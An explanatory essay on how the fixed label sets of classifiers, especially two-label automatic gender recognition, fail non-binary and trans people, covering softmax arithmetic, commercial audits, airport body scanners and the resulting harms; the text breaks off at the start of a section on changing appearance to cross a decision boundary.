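# When a Classifier's Built-in Categories Do Not Fit the People It Classifies

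## When a classifier has no right answer for a person

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are the programs that sort an online shop's product photos into shirts, coats and boots. Some classifiers sort people, such as automatic gender recognition software, which assigns a gender label to a person, usually from a face image. Companies sell it as a standard feature of face-analysis services, and it is used in advertising, security and health-care tools.

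A classifier can only output labels from its list of categories, called its label set. If none of the labels fits a person, the classifier will give them a wrong one, and a more accurate program with the same list will not help. Some people who work on the problem would improve the categories or let the program decline to give a label. Others want software to stop classifying people in this way at all, while some researchers defend even coarse categories as a way to detect discrimination.

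### From labels to an output

Most classifiers learn from examples. *More on binary vs. multi-class classifiers*, a university lecture (Hasegawa-Johnson and Hockenmaier, 2019), defines the task as finding a function that assigns correct labels to new items, given a collection of items that each have a label from a "label space". The label space is part of the problem's definition, so the function can only output labels from it, and training cannot add new ones.

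Automatic gender recognition classifies images of faces. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes the usual steps, which are to find and crop the face, standardize its position and lighting, extract features such as the arrangement of key points, and pass these to the classifier. The classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. During training, the program compares its scores with the label somebody attached to the image, then adjusts itself so that this label's score rises and the others fall. The attached labels are the ground truth, which means they count as correct whatever they are.

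People must choose a classifier's labels before training starts, and those who build face databases have mostly left little record of their reasons. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases used to train and test face-analysis software. The databases repeatedly labelled gender as "male" and "female", but followed no consistent scheme for race. The great majority cited no source for their categories and did not describe how anyone had labelled the images. A later survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), reached much the same finding and objected that the missing information gives "a false impression of objectivity".

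The recorded reasons for choosing categories can be quite practical. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the builders of FairFace, a face dataset, started from the race categories in common official use in the United States. They dropped two, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander and Native American, because they had too few pictures, and split "Asian" into four. For their own study, Maluleke and colleagues merged the resulting seven categories into three (Black, white, and everyone else) to make them easier to tell apart by eye. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) describes another dataset, whose makers decided in advance to label each face as male or female, young or old, and one of four races, two of which were "Asian (Chinese/Korean)" and "Asian (Indian)". A classifier trained on those labels has no correct race label for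 a Vietnamese or Mexican face.

### The closed-set assumption

Such a program works as intended only if every input fits at least one label in the set and no more than one. This is the closed-set assumption. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, calls it the method's "core structural assumption". Google's *Neural networks*, a page of the company's course for developers, gives the example of a picture of a bowl containing both apples and oranges, which requires a different method.

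A classifier can produce the same percentages whether or not any of its labels fits the person. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into percentages with the softmax function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. If the labels "male" and "female" score 2 and 1, the powers are about 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the percentages are 73% and 27%. A face whose features count heavily against both labels might score −5 and −6. The powers are then only about 0.0067 and 0.0025, but their sum is also small, so the percentages are again 73% and 27%.

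For two scores a and b, the first percentage is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ). This depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 1 in both cases, so the percentages are the same. Weak evidence for both labels therefore looks like moderate confidence in one. The 73% is the probability that "male" is right *if* the right answer is either "male" or "female".

Other designs keep more of the information. A developer can give each label its own yes-or-no output, and these outputs don't have to add up to 100%. In Google's example, four such outputs for a photo of a pear add up to 143%. An exercise in *Softmax Regression* adds a "neither" option with a fixed score of 0. The table applies both designs to the scores above.

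| Scores for "male" and "female" | Softmax over the two labels | Separate yes-or-no outputs | Softmax with "neither" fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73%, 27% | 88%, 73% | 67%, 24%, neither 9% |
| −5 and −6 | 73%, 27% | 0.7%, 0.2% | 0.7%, 0.2%, neither 99.1% |

The last two columns make the alternatives look somewhat better than they are, because they treat a score of −5 as real evidence against a label, which ordinary softmax training does not justify. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that shifting all of a typical classifier's scores by the same amount does not affect the model. Training therefore does not fix the overall level of the scores, and a −5 may mean nothing by itself. Researchers have devised several methods for detecting inputs outside the known categories, but reading the raw scores is not enough.

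Vision-language models, a newer kind of system, have the same problem even though their users can change the label set whenever they like. These models learn from images and text together and can match a picture to any list of written labels. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, showed that using such a list reintroduces the closed-set assumption, because the model compares the picture with each label and outputs the closest. They ran 50,000 photographs through six of these models twice. With all 1,000 categories on the list, the models labelled between 62% and 79% of the photographs correctly. In the second run, the researchers removed each photograph's own category from the list, so every output had to be wrong, and the models often gave the wrong category with high confidence.

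### Wrong, missing and inapplicable

A canvasser before an American election might have a sheet with two boxes for each house, Democrat and Republican, and choose between them by looking at the front yard. If she ticks Democrat for a Republican, that is a wrong label, because the right category was on the sheet. A Green voter has a missing label, because a category would fit but the sheet lacks it. For a man who wants no part in party politics, party is an inapplicable category, which means that no label of this kind fits the person, or that the person rejects being sorted this way. Adding more parties to the sheet would not help him, though it would help the Green voter.

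Quaresmini and Zanotti make a closely related distinction for gender. They separate people whom a system miscategorises but could in principle categorise correctly from people who cannot be categorised because they reject the very idea of classification by such labels. Many in the second group describe themselves as queer. The first group includes trans men (men whom others classed as female at birth) when the software wrongly labels them women. It also includes non-binary people, who do not recognise themselves in the division into men and women and for whom the label is usually missing. More varied training images might fix the wrong labels, but they cannot add a missing label to a program that has only two.

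After drawing the distinction, Quaresmini and Zanotti set aside the people who cannot be categorised. Their proposed program displays its predicted gender and gives the user five seconds to type a correction. It accepts "man", "woman" and "non-binary", and the designers can extend the list. If the user types anything else, the program returns its original prediction, so a person who fits none of the listed categories is still given the predicted one.

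Ordinary test scores don't show when a label is missing or a category doesn't apply. *Softmax Regression Implementation* computes accuracy as the share of test examples for which the highest-scoring label matches the recorded one. The recorded label comes from the same set the classifier chooses from. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 faces, 20 of them belonging to non-binary people, and the annotators had to mark every face male or female. A classifier that always agrees with the annotators scores 100% while mislabelling 20 people. If the makers of the test leave those 20 out because no label suited them, the score is still 100%. Detecting the errors requires information from outside the label set. The simplest way to get it is to find out how the people in the pictures describe themselves, as auditors of commercial gender recognition have done.

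### What "female" records

Counting errors also requires deciding what the label should record. For gender, there are at least four candidates, and people do not agree on which to use.

- **Sex** concerns the body: chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs. Most people are male or female; intersex people have features that do not fully match either type.
- **Gender identity** is, in the definition that Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, adopt, "a sense of oneself as a man, woman, or some other gender".
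- **Gender expression** is how a person presents to others, through hair, clothes, makeup and manner.
- **Perceived gender** is what other people take the person to be.

For most people, sex, gender identity and perceived gender match, which is why one word on a form usually covers all three. But they can differ for anyone. Suppose a shop assistant calls a woman with cropped hair and no makeup "sir". She is female and identifies as a woman, but the assistant perceives her as a man.

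A photograph shows a person's gender expression and some of their body but not their gender identity, so an annotator who works from photographs can only record a perception. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* makes this point about race labels, and it holds just as well for gender. The perception also depends on the annotator. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who label images for a living and on observation of their work, found that their backgrounds and perspectives shaped the labels they gave. Companies that sell gender recognition could at least state what their tools classify, but according to Quaresmini and Zanotti, they typically publish nothing to clarify whether it is gender identity or sex.

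*The Social Construction of Visualizations* (2025) notes that the US census offers two options for sex and does not collect gender. The chart designers in the study also worked with categories such as non-binary and transgender. Dong and Wang report that transgender advocates argue for putting identity first, because a definition based on something else can exclude trans women from the category of women. Dong and Wang accept the primacy of identity but think the relevant aspect of gender depends on how the classification is used. They borrow this argument from work on race, where perceived race matters for racial profiling and self-identified race matters for public-health statistics. On this view, a study of how employers treat applicants they perceive as women needs data on perceived gender, however the applicants identify. That seems right for research on discrimination, but it offers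 little to someone who objects to their own label.

The dispute reached a court through Giggle, a women-only app that checked new users with a selfie. Its makers advertised "a quick study of the person's bone structure to determine the female gender". *Facing Identity* (2024) criticises this as physiognomy serving an anti-trans idea of biological gender. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the software classed Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, as a woman and let her in. Some months later a human reviewer looked at her picture, classed her as a man and blocked her account, and Tickle sued. Quaresmini and Zanotti consider the software's output correct and the reviewer's decision a mistake. Anyone who takes "female" to mean sex will judge the reverse. Measuring the software's accuracy could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides would score it against different ground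 truths.

### Residual categories

Clerks and statisticians had to classify people who did not fit their categories long before face analysis existed. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from disease codes to the race laws of apartheid, Bowker and Star (1999) describe such a system as "a set of boxes". Ideally, it follows consistent principles, and its boxes are mutually exclusive and together cover everything. Bowker and Star had seen no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any ever could. A softmax classifier formally meets the last two because its percentages always add up to 100, whatever the input.

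Paper systems have generally added a residual category, such as "other" or "unspecified", for whatever the named categories leave out. Star traced her interest in these categories to her childhood in Rhode Island, where the neighbourhood children asked every newcomer "what are you?" and expected some mixture of Italian, French or Portuguese. When she answered that she was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, they looked puzzled or asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic.

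Star's later essay *Residual Categories* (2010) lists the forms that the leftover category takes in official systems, including "none of the above", "not stated", "don't know" and "refused to answer". People end up there for very different reasons. One is afraid of whoever is running the survey, another does not understand the question, and a third has a condition that medicine has not yet named. A tick beside "other" is evidence that the named categories failed, but it does not show whether the person needs another label or wants none.

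Classifications often put people in a residual category because their group is too small to list separately. When Star wrote, the official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for rare occupations, and she observed that such a rule would put the Prime Minister in a residual category. FairFace's builders similarly dropped Native Americans for lack of pictures, but their label set had no residual category, and neither does a gender classifier with two labels.

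## What audits of automatic gender recognition found

A business that wants gender labels for its photographs usually rents the software. Its programmers send each picture over the internet to a service run by Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller firm, which carries out the steps described earlier, from finding the face to picking a label. The programmers receive only a short list of results, such as the face's location, an estimated age, a gender and sometimes a score.

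Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, looked at ten such services. Eight of them classified gender, each with exactly two labels. Seven used male and female, while Clarifai classified "gender appearance" as "masculine" or "feminine". When a service gave a score for its chosen label, the score was never below 0.5, as one would expect when the scores for two labels add up to 1. Clarifai scored a young woman standing next to a statue 0.500002 for feminine and 0.49997 for masculine. A customer's program that reads only the label can't distinguish this near-tie from a score of 0.99.

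Quaresmini and Zanotti find the research literature unclear on which features decide the gender label. Systems usually crop out the neck and background before they extract features, and some analyses also leave out hair, but other studies find that hair matters a great deal. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker cite a study in which hair length did not predict whether a classifier would be right, while eyes, lips and cheeks did, possibly because of makeup.

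Outsiders can audit a service without knowing how it works. They send it photographs of people whose gender they have recorded independently, and count how often the service's labels match their records. The result depends a good deal on how they recorded gender.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether commercial gender recognition worked equally well on dark and light skin. The two existing test sets they checked were poorly suited to this because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin. They instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then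 split into "lighter" and "darker" halves. Annotators labelled gender based on the person's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance in the photograph.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that the services mislabelled.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
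|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The two most quoted error rates come from different companies. IBM's service mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while Face++ mislabelled 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, the highest error rate among the three services for that group. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72.4% of the errors. Publishing only overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would have hidden this disparity.

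Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. The services still mislabelled between 23.8% and 36% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the companies' training data, and they did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause.

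Later papers have misreported some of these results. Quaresmini and Zanotti attribute them to Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, the companies in the 2019 audit described below. Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024), in *Decoding faces*, take the figures to mean that the software was more likely to classify people as women than as men, but most of the errors were women labelled as men. Some of the confusion comes from the original paper's tables, which use the heading "positive predictive value". That term normally means the share of "female" labels that are correct. Here it must mean the share of women labelled correctly, because the South African figures are consistent only with that meaning.

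*Gender Shades* measured how often classifiers chose the wrong gender label, but it could not have detected that a label was missing. The ground truth was the gender that annotators perceived, and they had only two options, so they would have recorded a non-binary member of parliament as a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender "reductionist" and used it because the products they were testing used it too.

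### Where the two labels come from

Academic researchers were using the same two labels. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences on pattern recognition. Pennisi later reported that 94.8% of the papers treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as physiological, meaning that it can be read from the body.

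The last figure is lower partly because the sample combined papers about gender recognition with papers that only used it as a convenient test of a general method. Among the papers about gender recognition, more than 80% treated gender as purely physiological, according to Vice. Keyes also read 12 papers by researchers who had used the software as a tool, for instance to compare how men and women behave on social media, and found similar assumptions and no discussion of the problems.

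Keyes counted implicit reliance on an assumption as well as explicit statements of it. A researcher who used a dataset with two labels because no other was available could therefore count as treating gender as binary, whatever they believed. This makes the percentages a poor guide to researchers' opinions but a better one to what the software can do, since a program trained on two labels can assign only those two.

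Face datasets also often lack explanations of their labels. Of the 92 face databases in the survey by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 33 label each image, all of them for gender and 15 for race. Only 4 of the 33 include any description of how the gender labels were decided, and only 6 of the 15 explain the race labels. One of the 4 is the set of portraits from *Gender Shades*.

PubFig, a database of public figures, oddly had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but no plain "female". Its builders paid three people to label each picture and kept a label only when all three agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also discards the labels for faces on which people disagree, probably including many that a two-label scheme fits badly. The builders of another database, RAF-DB, recorded 5% of their faces as "unsure". IBM's researchers tried a score between 0 and 1 instead of two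 categories, but this still placed each person on a line from one sex to the other.

Race labels varied far more. One database had two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig had White, Asian, Black and Indian. Microsoft researchers used the terms "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" to describe a collection of celebrity photographs, since withdrawn, and took these terms to cover all the major races in the world. Three databases had an "other" category. The builders of the MORPH database found 33 people whose photographs carried conflicting race labels. They settled some cases by majority and others by agreeing among themselves after looking at the pictures, and they put the rest under "Other".

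A gender classifier trained on labels that annotators chose by looking at pictures learns to predict how people's gender appears to others. The data doesn't include how the people in the pictures would describe their own gender.

### Testing against people's own labels

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker used people's own descriptions of their gender as ground truth. They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts which words people use for their gender, and chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags and had a fairly clear meaning: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer (a broad term for genders outside the usual two) and #agender (having no gender). For each hashtag they collected 350 public photographs, 2,450 in all, from Instagram's feed of recent posts, because its feed of top posts favours celebrities and influencers. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures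 of a single face with at least three quarters visible, so the software had close to ideal conditions.

Four companies' services classified the pictures. For scoring, "male" counted as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
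| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

With 350 pictures in a group, a rate near 70% could be off by about five points either way by chance, which is much less than the gap between 70% and 98%. All four services did worse on trans men than on any other group they could have labelled correctly. According to the article's text, Microsoft did best of the four on trans men, but by the counts in its table, Clarifai did.

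Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker inferred the zeros in the last column without testing, reasoning that a service with two labels cannot be right about someone whom neither fits. The three hashtags accounted for 1,050 of the 2,450 pictures. The services averaged 88% correct on the other four groups and 51% on all seven. Even a service that never mislabelled a man or a woman would reach only 57% on all seven. Non-binary people are a far smaller share of the public than of this dataset, so the 51% does not estimate how often the software would be right in a shop or an airport. But the drop from 88% shows how much a test score can depend on whom the testers include.

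The same companies also sold image labelling services, which describe whatever is in a picture using a list of thousands of labels. These services can apply several labels at once, like the separate yes-or-no outputs described earlier. Microsoft's gave one woman in a red dress the labels "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". Amazon's labelled one picture "female" with a score of 0.61, while Amazon's face classifier labelled the same picture female with a score of 0.99. The labelling services could also leave gender out and return "person". Despite the long list of labels, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker saw labels for men and boys but none for trans men.

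### Does the software simply record birth sex?

Some people interpret the 2019 results differently. The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* reports them as showing that the software recognizes people's sex. If that is right, the "errors" on trans people are not errors, because the software was correctly classifying their sex rather than their gender identity.

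Software that reliably recorded birth sex would label nearly all trans women male and nearly all trans men female. On average, the four services labelled 12.7% of the trans women male and 29.5% of the trans men female. The highest rate for any service was Amazon's, which labelled 38.3% of trans men female. The labels therefore matched trans people's gender identity much more often than their birth sex.

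The label was also an unreliable indicator of trans people's gender identity. It agreed with the hashtag for about 98% of the pictures under #man and #woman, but for only 87% of pictures of trans women and 70% of pictures of trans men.

Appearance fits the results better than sex or identity does. The software seems to respond to how a face looks in the picture, which for most people agrees with both. Many trans people look, in photographs they have chosen, like the men or women they are, and the software labels them accordingly. Others don't, or do only to some of the services. The training data also support this reading, since annotators could record only what they saw, and Clarifai itself named its classifier "gender appearance". *My Kind of Woman* (2024) adds a little support from outside the trans groups, in a test where accuracy varied with attractiveness, which is neither sex nor identity.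 Amazon's software correctly labelled every woman in the set classed as attractive, but only 88.96% of those classed as unattractive.

The software may be responding to physical signs of sex that hormones change, such as a beard grown on testosterone. The audit cannot rule this out, because it cannot separate the effect of bodies from that of clothes, hair and makeup. But this explanation does not support the birth-sex reading, because the software would still be classifying the face as it looks now rather than detecting the sex recorded on a birth certificate.

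The appearance reading is vague enough to fit almost any mixture of results. It also can't mean appearance as a person would judge it. Microsoft's service classed a bearded trans man as female. Amazon's did the same with a shirtless trans man whose chest showed surgical scars, while the other three services classed him as male. IBM's service classed a man in drag as female, and Microsoft's classed him as male. Three services classed an agender person in a T-shirt reading "not cis" as male, and Amazon's classed them as female ("cis" describes someone whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). Each company seems to have trained its software on a somewhat different idea of what men and women look like.

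Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker suggest that trans men may have fared worst because the pictures labelled "male" in the training data were less varied than those labelled "female", so the software classifies a narrower range of faces as men. They also acknowledge that the trans women in their sample may have presented in more conventional ways. Nobody outside the companies can check the first explanation, because the training data are secret.

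### Hashtags and chosen photographs

A hashtag is better evidence of someone's identity than an annotator's guess, but it is less precise than a questionnaire answer. Many of the posts carried two or more of the seven tags. The #man group probably includes some trans men, and the #woman group some trans women. Some people who use #transwoman call themselves trans women but not women, and some are also non-binary. The audit counted "female" as correct for them, though it may not have been, so it may overstate the software's accuracy. The tags also don't state anyone's birth sex, so the test of the birth-sex reading relies on what #transman and #transwoman usually mean. Even a fair number of exceptions to those meanings would not close the gap between 12.7% and nearly 100%.

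How the pictures were chosen is a bigger problem. People choose what they post, and someone who tags a photograph #transwoman has probably picked one in which she looks the way she wants to look. She can't choose how a security camera in a shop captures her, so the software might do worse on her there. But some people post because they are in the middle of a transition and want to record it, and their faces may be harder to label than those of people who transitioned years ago. Trans people who don't tag themselves in public are missing from the data. It is not clear whether these effects together make the software look more or less accurate than it is.

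The sample may also explain why the results differ from those of *Gender Shades*, in which IBM's and Microsoft's classifiers both did worse on women than on men. On the Instagram pictures, both did slightly better on #woman than on #man. The companies may have changed their software in the two years between the tests, but the official portraits in *Gender Shades* are also very different from Instagram photographs, and Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker did not record skin colour. They therefore couldn't test whether darker-skinned trans people fared worse than lighter-skinned ones, though the earlier results give some reason to suspect it.

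No one can settle these questions by running the same pictures again, and a new audit has to build its own dataset. The researchers destroyed the files when they finished and never published them, to protect the people pictured. This was probably right, because a collection of labelled trans faces could help someone build software to identify trans people.

### The 2026 audit

In *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, Ferreira and Valença (2026) audited the commercial services Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI in July 2026. They searched each company's public documents rather than sending its service pictures, looking for evidence that the company followed 19 recommended practices, such as assessing whether gender labels are needed at all and including a non-binary view of gender. If they found none, they marked the practice as not followed.

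Amazon and Face++ still sort faces into two genders by physical features, and neither says what data it used to train its software. Google, which removed gender labels from its service in 2020, did much better on the list.

This method measures openness more than behaviour. A company that does something well but doesn't publish it gets no credit. The marks can also be strange. Google got no credit for not inferring gender from external characteristics alone, although its service no longer infers gender. Ferreira and Valença defend the method partly by pointing out that there are few datasets of trans and non-binary people to test with. But the audit contains no new error rates, so it cannot show whether Amazon's software has improved since 2019, when it mislabelled 38% of trans men.

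Amazon's gender prediction still recognizes only two genders. The company's documentation says the prediction is not meant to categorize anyone's gender identity, which fits the reading that it describes appearance. Yet Ferreira and Valença found that Amazon also maintains databases of celebrities that classify some people as non-binary.

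## How a category that does not fit turns into harm

A label that doesn't fit may not affect anyone. If a shop's camera counts a non-binary customer as a man and nobody looks at the count, it is hard to say who is worse off. Harm starts when someone makes a decision based on the label, or when the person learns of it and feels insulted. It can also happen less directly, when a group disappears from the statistics or when people change how they look to get the label they want.

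Researchers who study fairness in software usually distinguish allocative harm, which denies people something such as a job or passage through a gate, from representational harm, which portrays them in a demeaning way. *Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) discusses an example of representational harm from a spoken-word piece by Buolamwini. In the piece, Amazon's software labels a photograph of Ida B. Wells, the Black journalist who documented lynchings, as male with 92.9% certainty. Wells died in 1931, so the software couldn't deny her anything, but the label repeats a long-standing racist portrayal of Black women as less feminine than white women.

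### A decision that depends on the label

At American airports, a choice between two labels once determined whom officers searched. In *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock (2020) describes going through a body scanner in Detroit in June 2017. Costanza-Chock is non-binary and trans, with a mostly feminine appearance.

The scanner uses millimetre-length waves to find objects under clothing. Before each scan, an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints, pressed a blue button for male or a pink one for female. Quinan and Pezzack (2020) note in *A Biometric Logic of Revelation* that the officer had to decide quickly. The software then compared the scan with a statistical norm for bodies of that sex. If some area differed too much, a screen showed it in yellow on an outline of a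 body.

Officers usually pressed "female" on the scanner for Costanza-Chock, and the software highlighted the groin; if they pressed "male", it highlighted the chest. Either way, an officer then had to search Costanza-Chock by hand. TSA policy assigned the search to an officer of the gender that the traveller presented as, so someone had to choose between the same two labels again. "Neither" would have been honest, Costanza-Chock writes, but officers did not accept it. In Detroit, a male officer called out "I'll do it!" and walked over. The woman operating the scanner stopped him and asked Costanza-Chock for a preference while a line of travellers watched. She then did the search herself.

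This is one person's testimony, but TSA confirms part of it. Its advice page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, describes the button and states that officers chose according to how the traveller presented. The explanation based on body norms is Costanza-Chock's own, and it fits what happened to others. According to Marie Claire's *A Transgender Woman Had a Humiliating TSA Experience*, officers in Orlando pressed "female" for Shadi Petosky, a trans woman, and the scanner reported an "anomaly". When she explained, an officer told her to go back in to be scanned as a man. DNA Magazine's *Airport Body Scanners Aren’t Programmed For Trans People* reports that staff in Melbourne offered much the same to Jade Darko, another trans woman.

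The officers who scanned Petosky and Darko as women had labelled them correctly. But they chose the button by how a traveller looked in her clothes, and the software used that choice to predict the body underneath. A second scan as a man might have cleared both women, if they were willing to be called men in public. It would not have helped Costanza-Chock, because the scanner had no label for a body that fitted neither norm.

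How often this happened is much less certain. ProPublica asked transgender and gender-nonconforming people for their experiences and received 174 responses, many of which described humiliating treatment after a scanner flagged them. People with a bad story are more likely to respond, so the responses don't show how common such treatment is. Official complaints are no better a measure, because only 14 of the 174 had filed one. Many of the others said they didn't know how, feared outing themselves or didn't want to relive the experience. *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the advocacy group National Center for Transgender Equality, says that trans people get through security without incident most of the time.

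Better evidence of the effect comes from people with less reason to exaggerate it. *Aviation Security* (Sherman, 2023) is testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It reports that seven outside organisations and TSA officials at four airports told the auditors that the scanners could send some passengers for extra screening more often than others, including trans passengers, people with disabilities and people who wear religious headwear. The auditors recommended that TSA collect data on these referrals, and TSA had begun doing this by 2023.

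TSA no longer uses the two buttons. It announced in March 2022 that it would replace the software, and TSA's *Transgender Passengers*, as it stood in July 2024, dates the change to a "gender-neutral algorithm" to June 2023. There seem to have been no reports since then of the buttons returning. TSA removed the question instead of adding a third button for people like Costanza-Chock. The creator of the scanning technology had called the question unnecessary years earlier, according to Pacific Standard's *Trans Rights*.

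The agency says the new software halved the false alarm rate. That figure covers all passengers, and trans passengers are such a small share of them that the overall rate could halve even if the rate for trans passengers stayed the same. It is reasonable to expect that their rate fell too, because the new software doesn't compare anyone with a male or female norm, but the figure doesn't show this.

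The search that follows an alarm still depends on two categories, and the rule for it has become stricter. In 2024 travellers could tell the officer their gender identity and ask for a search by an officer of that gender. In February 2025 TSA changed its policy to comply with an executive order that recognises only two unchangeable sexes. According to internal documents that WSB-TV quotes from an Associated Press report, searches now go by the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer, and trans officers are barred from doing them. Danielle Mittereder, a trans woman who works as a TSA officer near Washington, is suing over that ban. Officers at a checkpoint can't observe what sex a traveller was at birth, so they probably rely on appearance or documents. Transgender Law Center's *Traveling While Trans* (2026), a guide updated in June, says that no recent TSA policy directs officers to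 scrutinise the gender markers on documents.

Other decisions have also depended on labels. The women-only app Giggle put trans women through extra verification steps, and some formulas for kidney function gave different results depending on the race a doctor entered.

### The insult of being labelled

Misgendering can hurt even when no decision follows from it. *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada* draws on the answers of 1,091 non-binary respondents to Trans PULSE Canada, a community-based survey of trans and non-binary people. Of these respondents, 59% said others misgendered them daily, 30% weekly or monthly, and 11% yearly or less. Most (58%) were very or quite upset when it happened, and about one in eight corrected people most or all of the time.

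The link to lasting harm is weaker than those figures might suggest. Trans PULSE Canada's conference presentation *Impact of Misgendering on Non Binary Peoples Health and Wellbeing in Canada* (2022) reported only "some evidence" that people misgendered less often had better mental health, and called for larger samples. The team also thought the effect might depend on who does the misgendering, where, and whether it is deliberate.

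*Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* used data from 610 non-binary people in the United States and Canada. Those who reported more misgendering and more dismissal of their gender also reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The data were cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured everything at one time. Misgendering may have caused the symptoms, but people with such symptoms may also notice or remember more of it, and hostile surroundings could produce both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

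These studies measured misgendering by people, so they can't show whether a machine's label hurts as much. It may hurt less, since a machine has no ill will and much of the software that assigns gender labels never displays them to the person. But Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that someone who is misgendered in conversation can object and the speaker can apologise, while a classifier usually offers no such chance. Their contrast is right in principle, though the Canadian respondents seldom objected when they could.

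Dong and Wang worry more about authority. Software seems objective, so its guesses can make other people's guesses about gender look more respectable and help excuse deliberate hostility. They also argue that telling people they don't look like the gender they are is generally insulting, even if the label claims to describe only appearance. If so, Amazon's statement that its predictions do not categorise gender identity would not remove the insult. A vaguer description, such as "more masculine", would be milder but still presumptuous. These points are arguments, not measurements, and it would be a mistake to treat the 59% or the trauma findings as evidence about machines.

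### Disappearing from the statistics

An error rate is the number of errors in a group divided by the number of people in it. If nobody records who belongs to the group, neither number can be counted.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, of whom 490 are men, 490 are women and 20 are non-binary. The employer's software records ten of the non-binary applicants as men and ten as women. The employer interviews 150 men, 150 women and none of the non-binary applicants. A report will show that 30% of each recorded group got an interview, 150 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. Anyone checking it for discrimination will find equal rates, and collecting more data of the same kind won't change that.

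A group can be left out of reported results even after someone has counted it. Quaresmini and Zanotti reprint the accuracy figures from the 2019 audit of gender classifiers in a table, but leave out the hashtags for non-binary, genderqueer and agender people, on which every service scored 0%. They disclose both the omission and the failure in the text, but a reader who copies only the table would think the worst result was 61.7%.

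After years of complaints, auditors had to ask TSA to start recording why airport scanners sent people for extra screening. Counting referrals won't reveal a disparity unless the agency can also tell which travellers belong to the affected groups. The agency now has fewer ways to tell. Mittereder's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an internal TSA document from February 2025 forbids the use of "Gender X", a marker for people who are neither male nor female, on the agency's forms. The complaint quotes the document directly.

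A missing category hides disparities as a matter of arithmetic, but it is harder to show that anyone would have acted on the missing numbers. Some people also have good reason to stay out of the data. Some of the travellers who never complained to TSA were afraid of outing themselves, and a government that counts trans people accurately can also find them more easily. A group may be safer uncounted for a time, but it will then have no figures to show when it asks for a change.

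### Changing to fit the boundary

A classifier with two labels has a decision boundary, the line where their scores are equal. Someone who gets the wrong label can sometimes cross that line by changing their hair or makeup and trying again.

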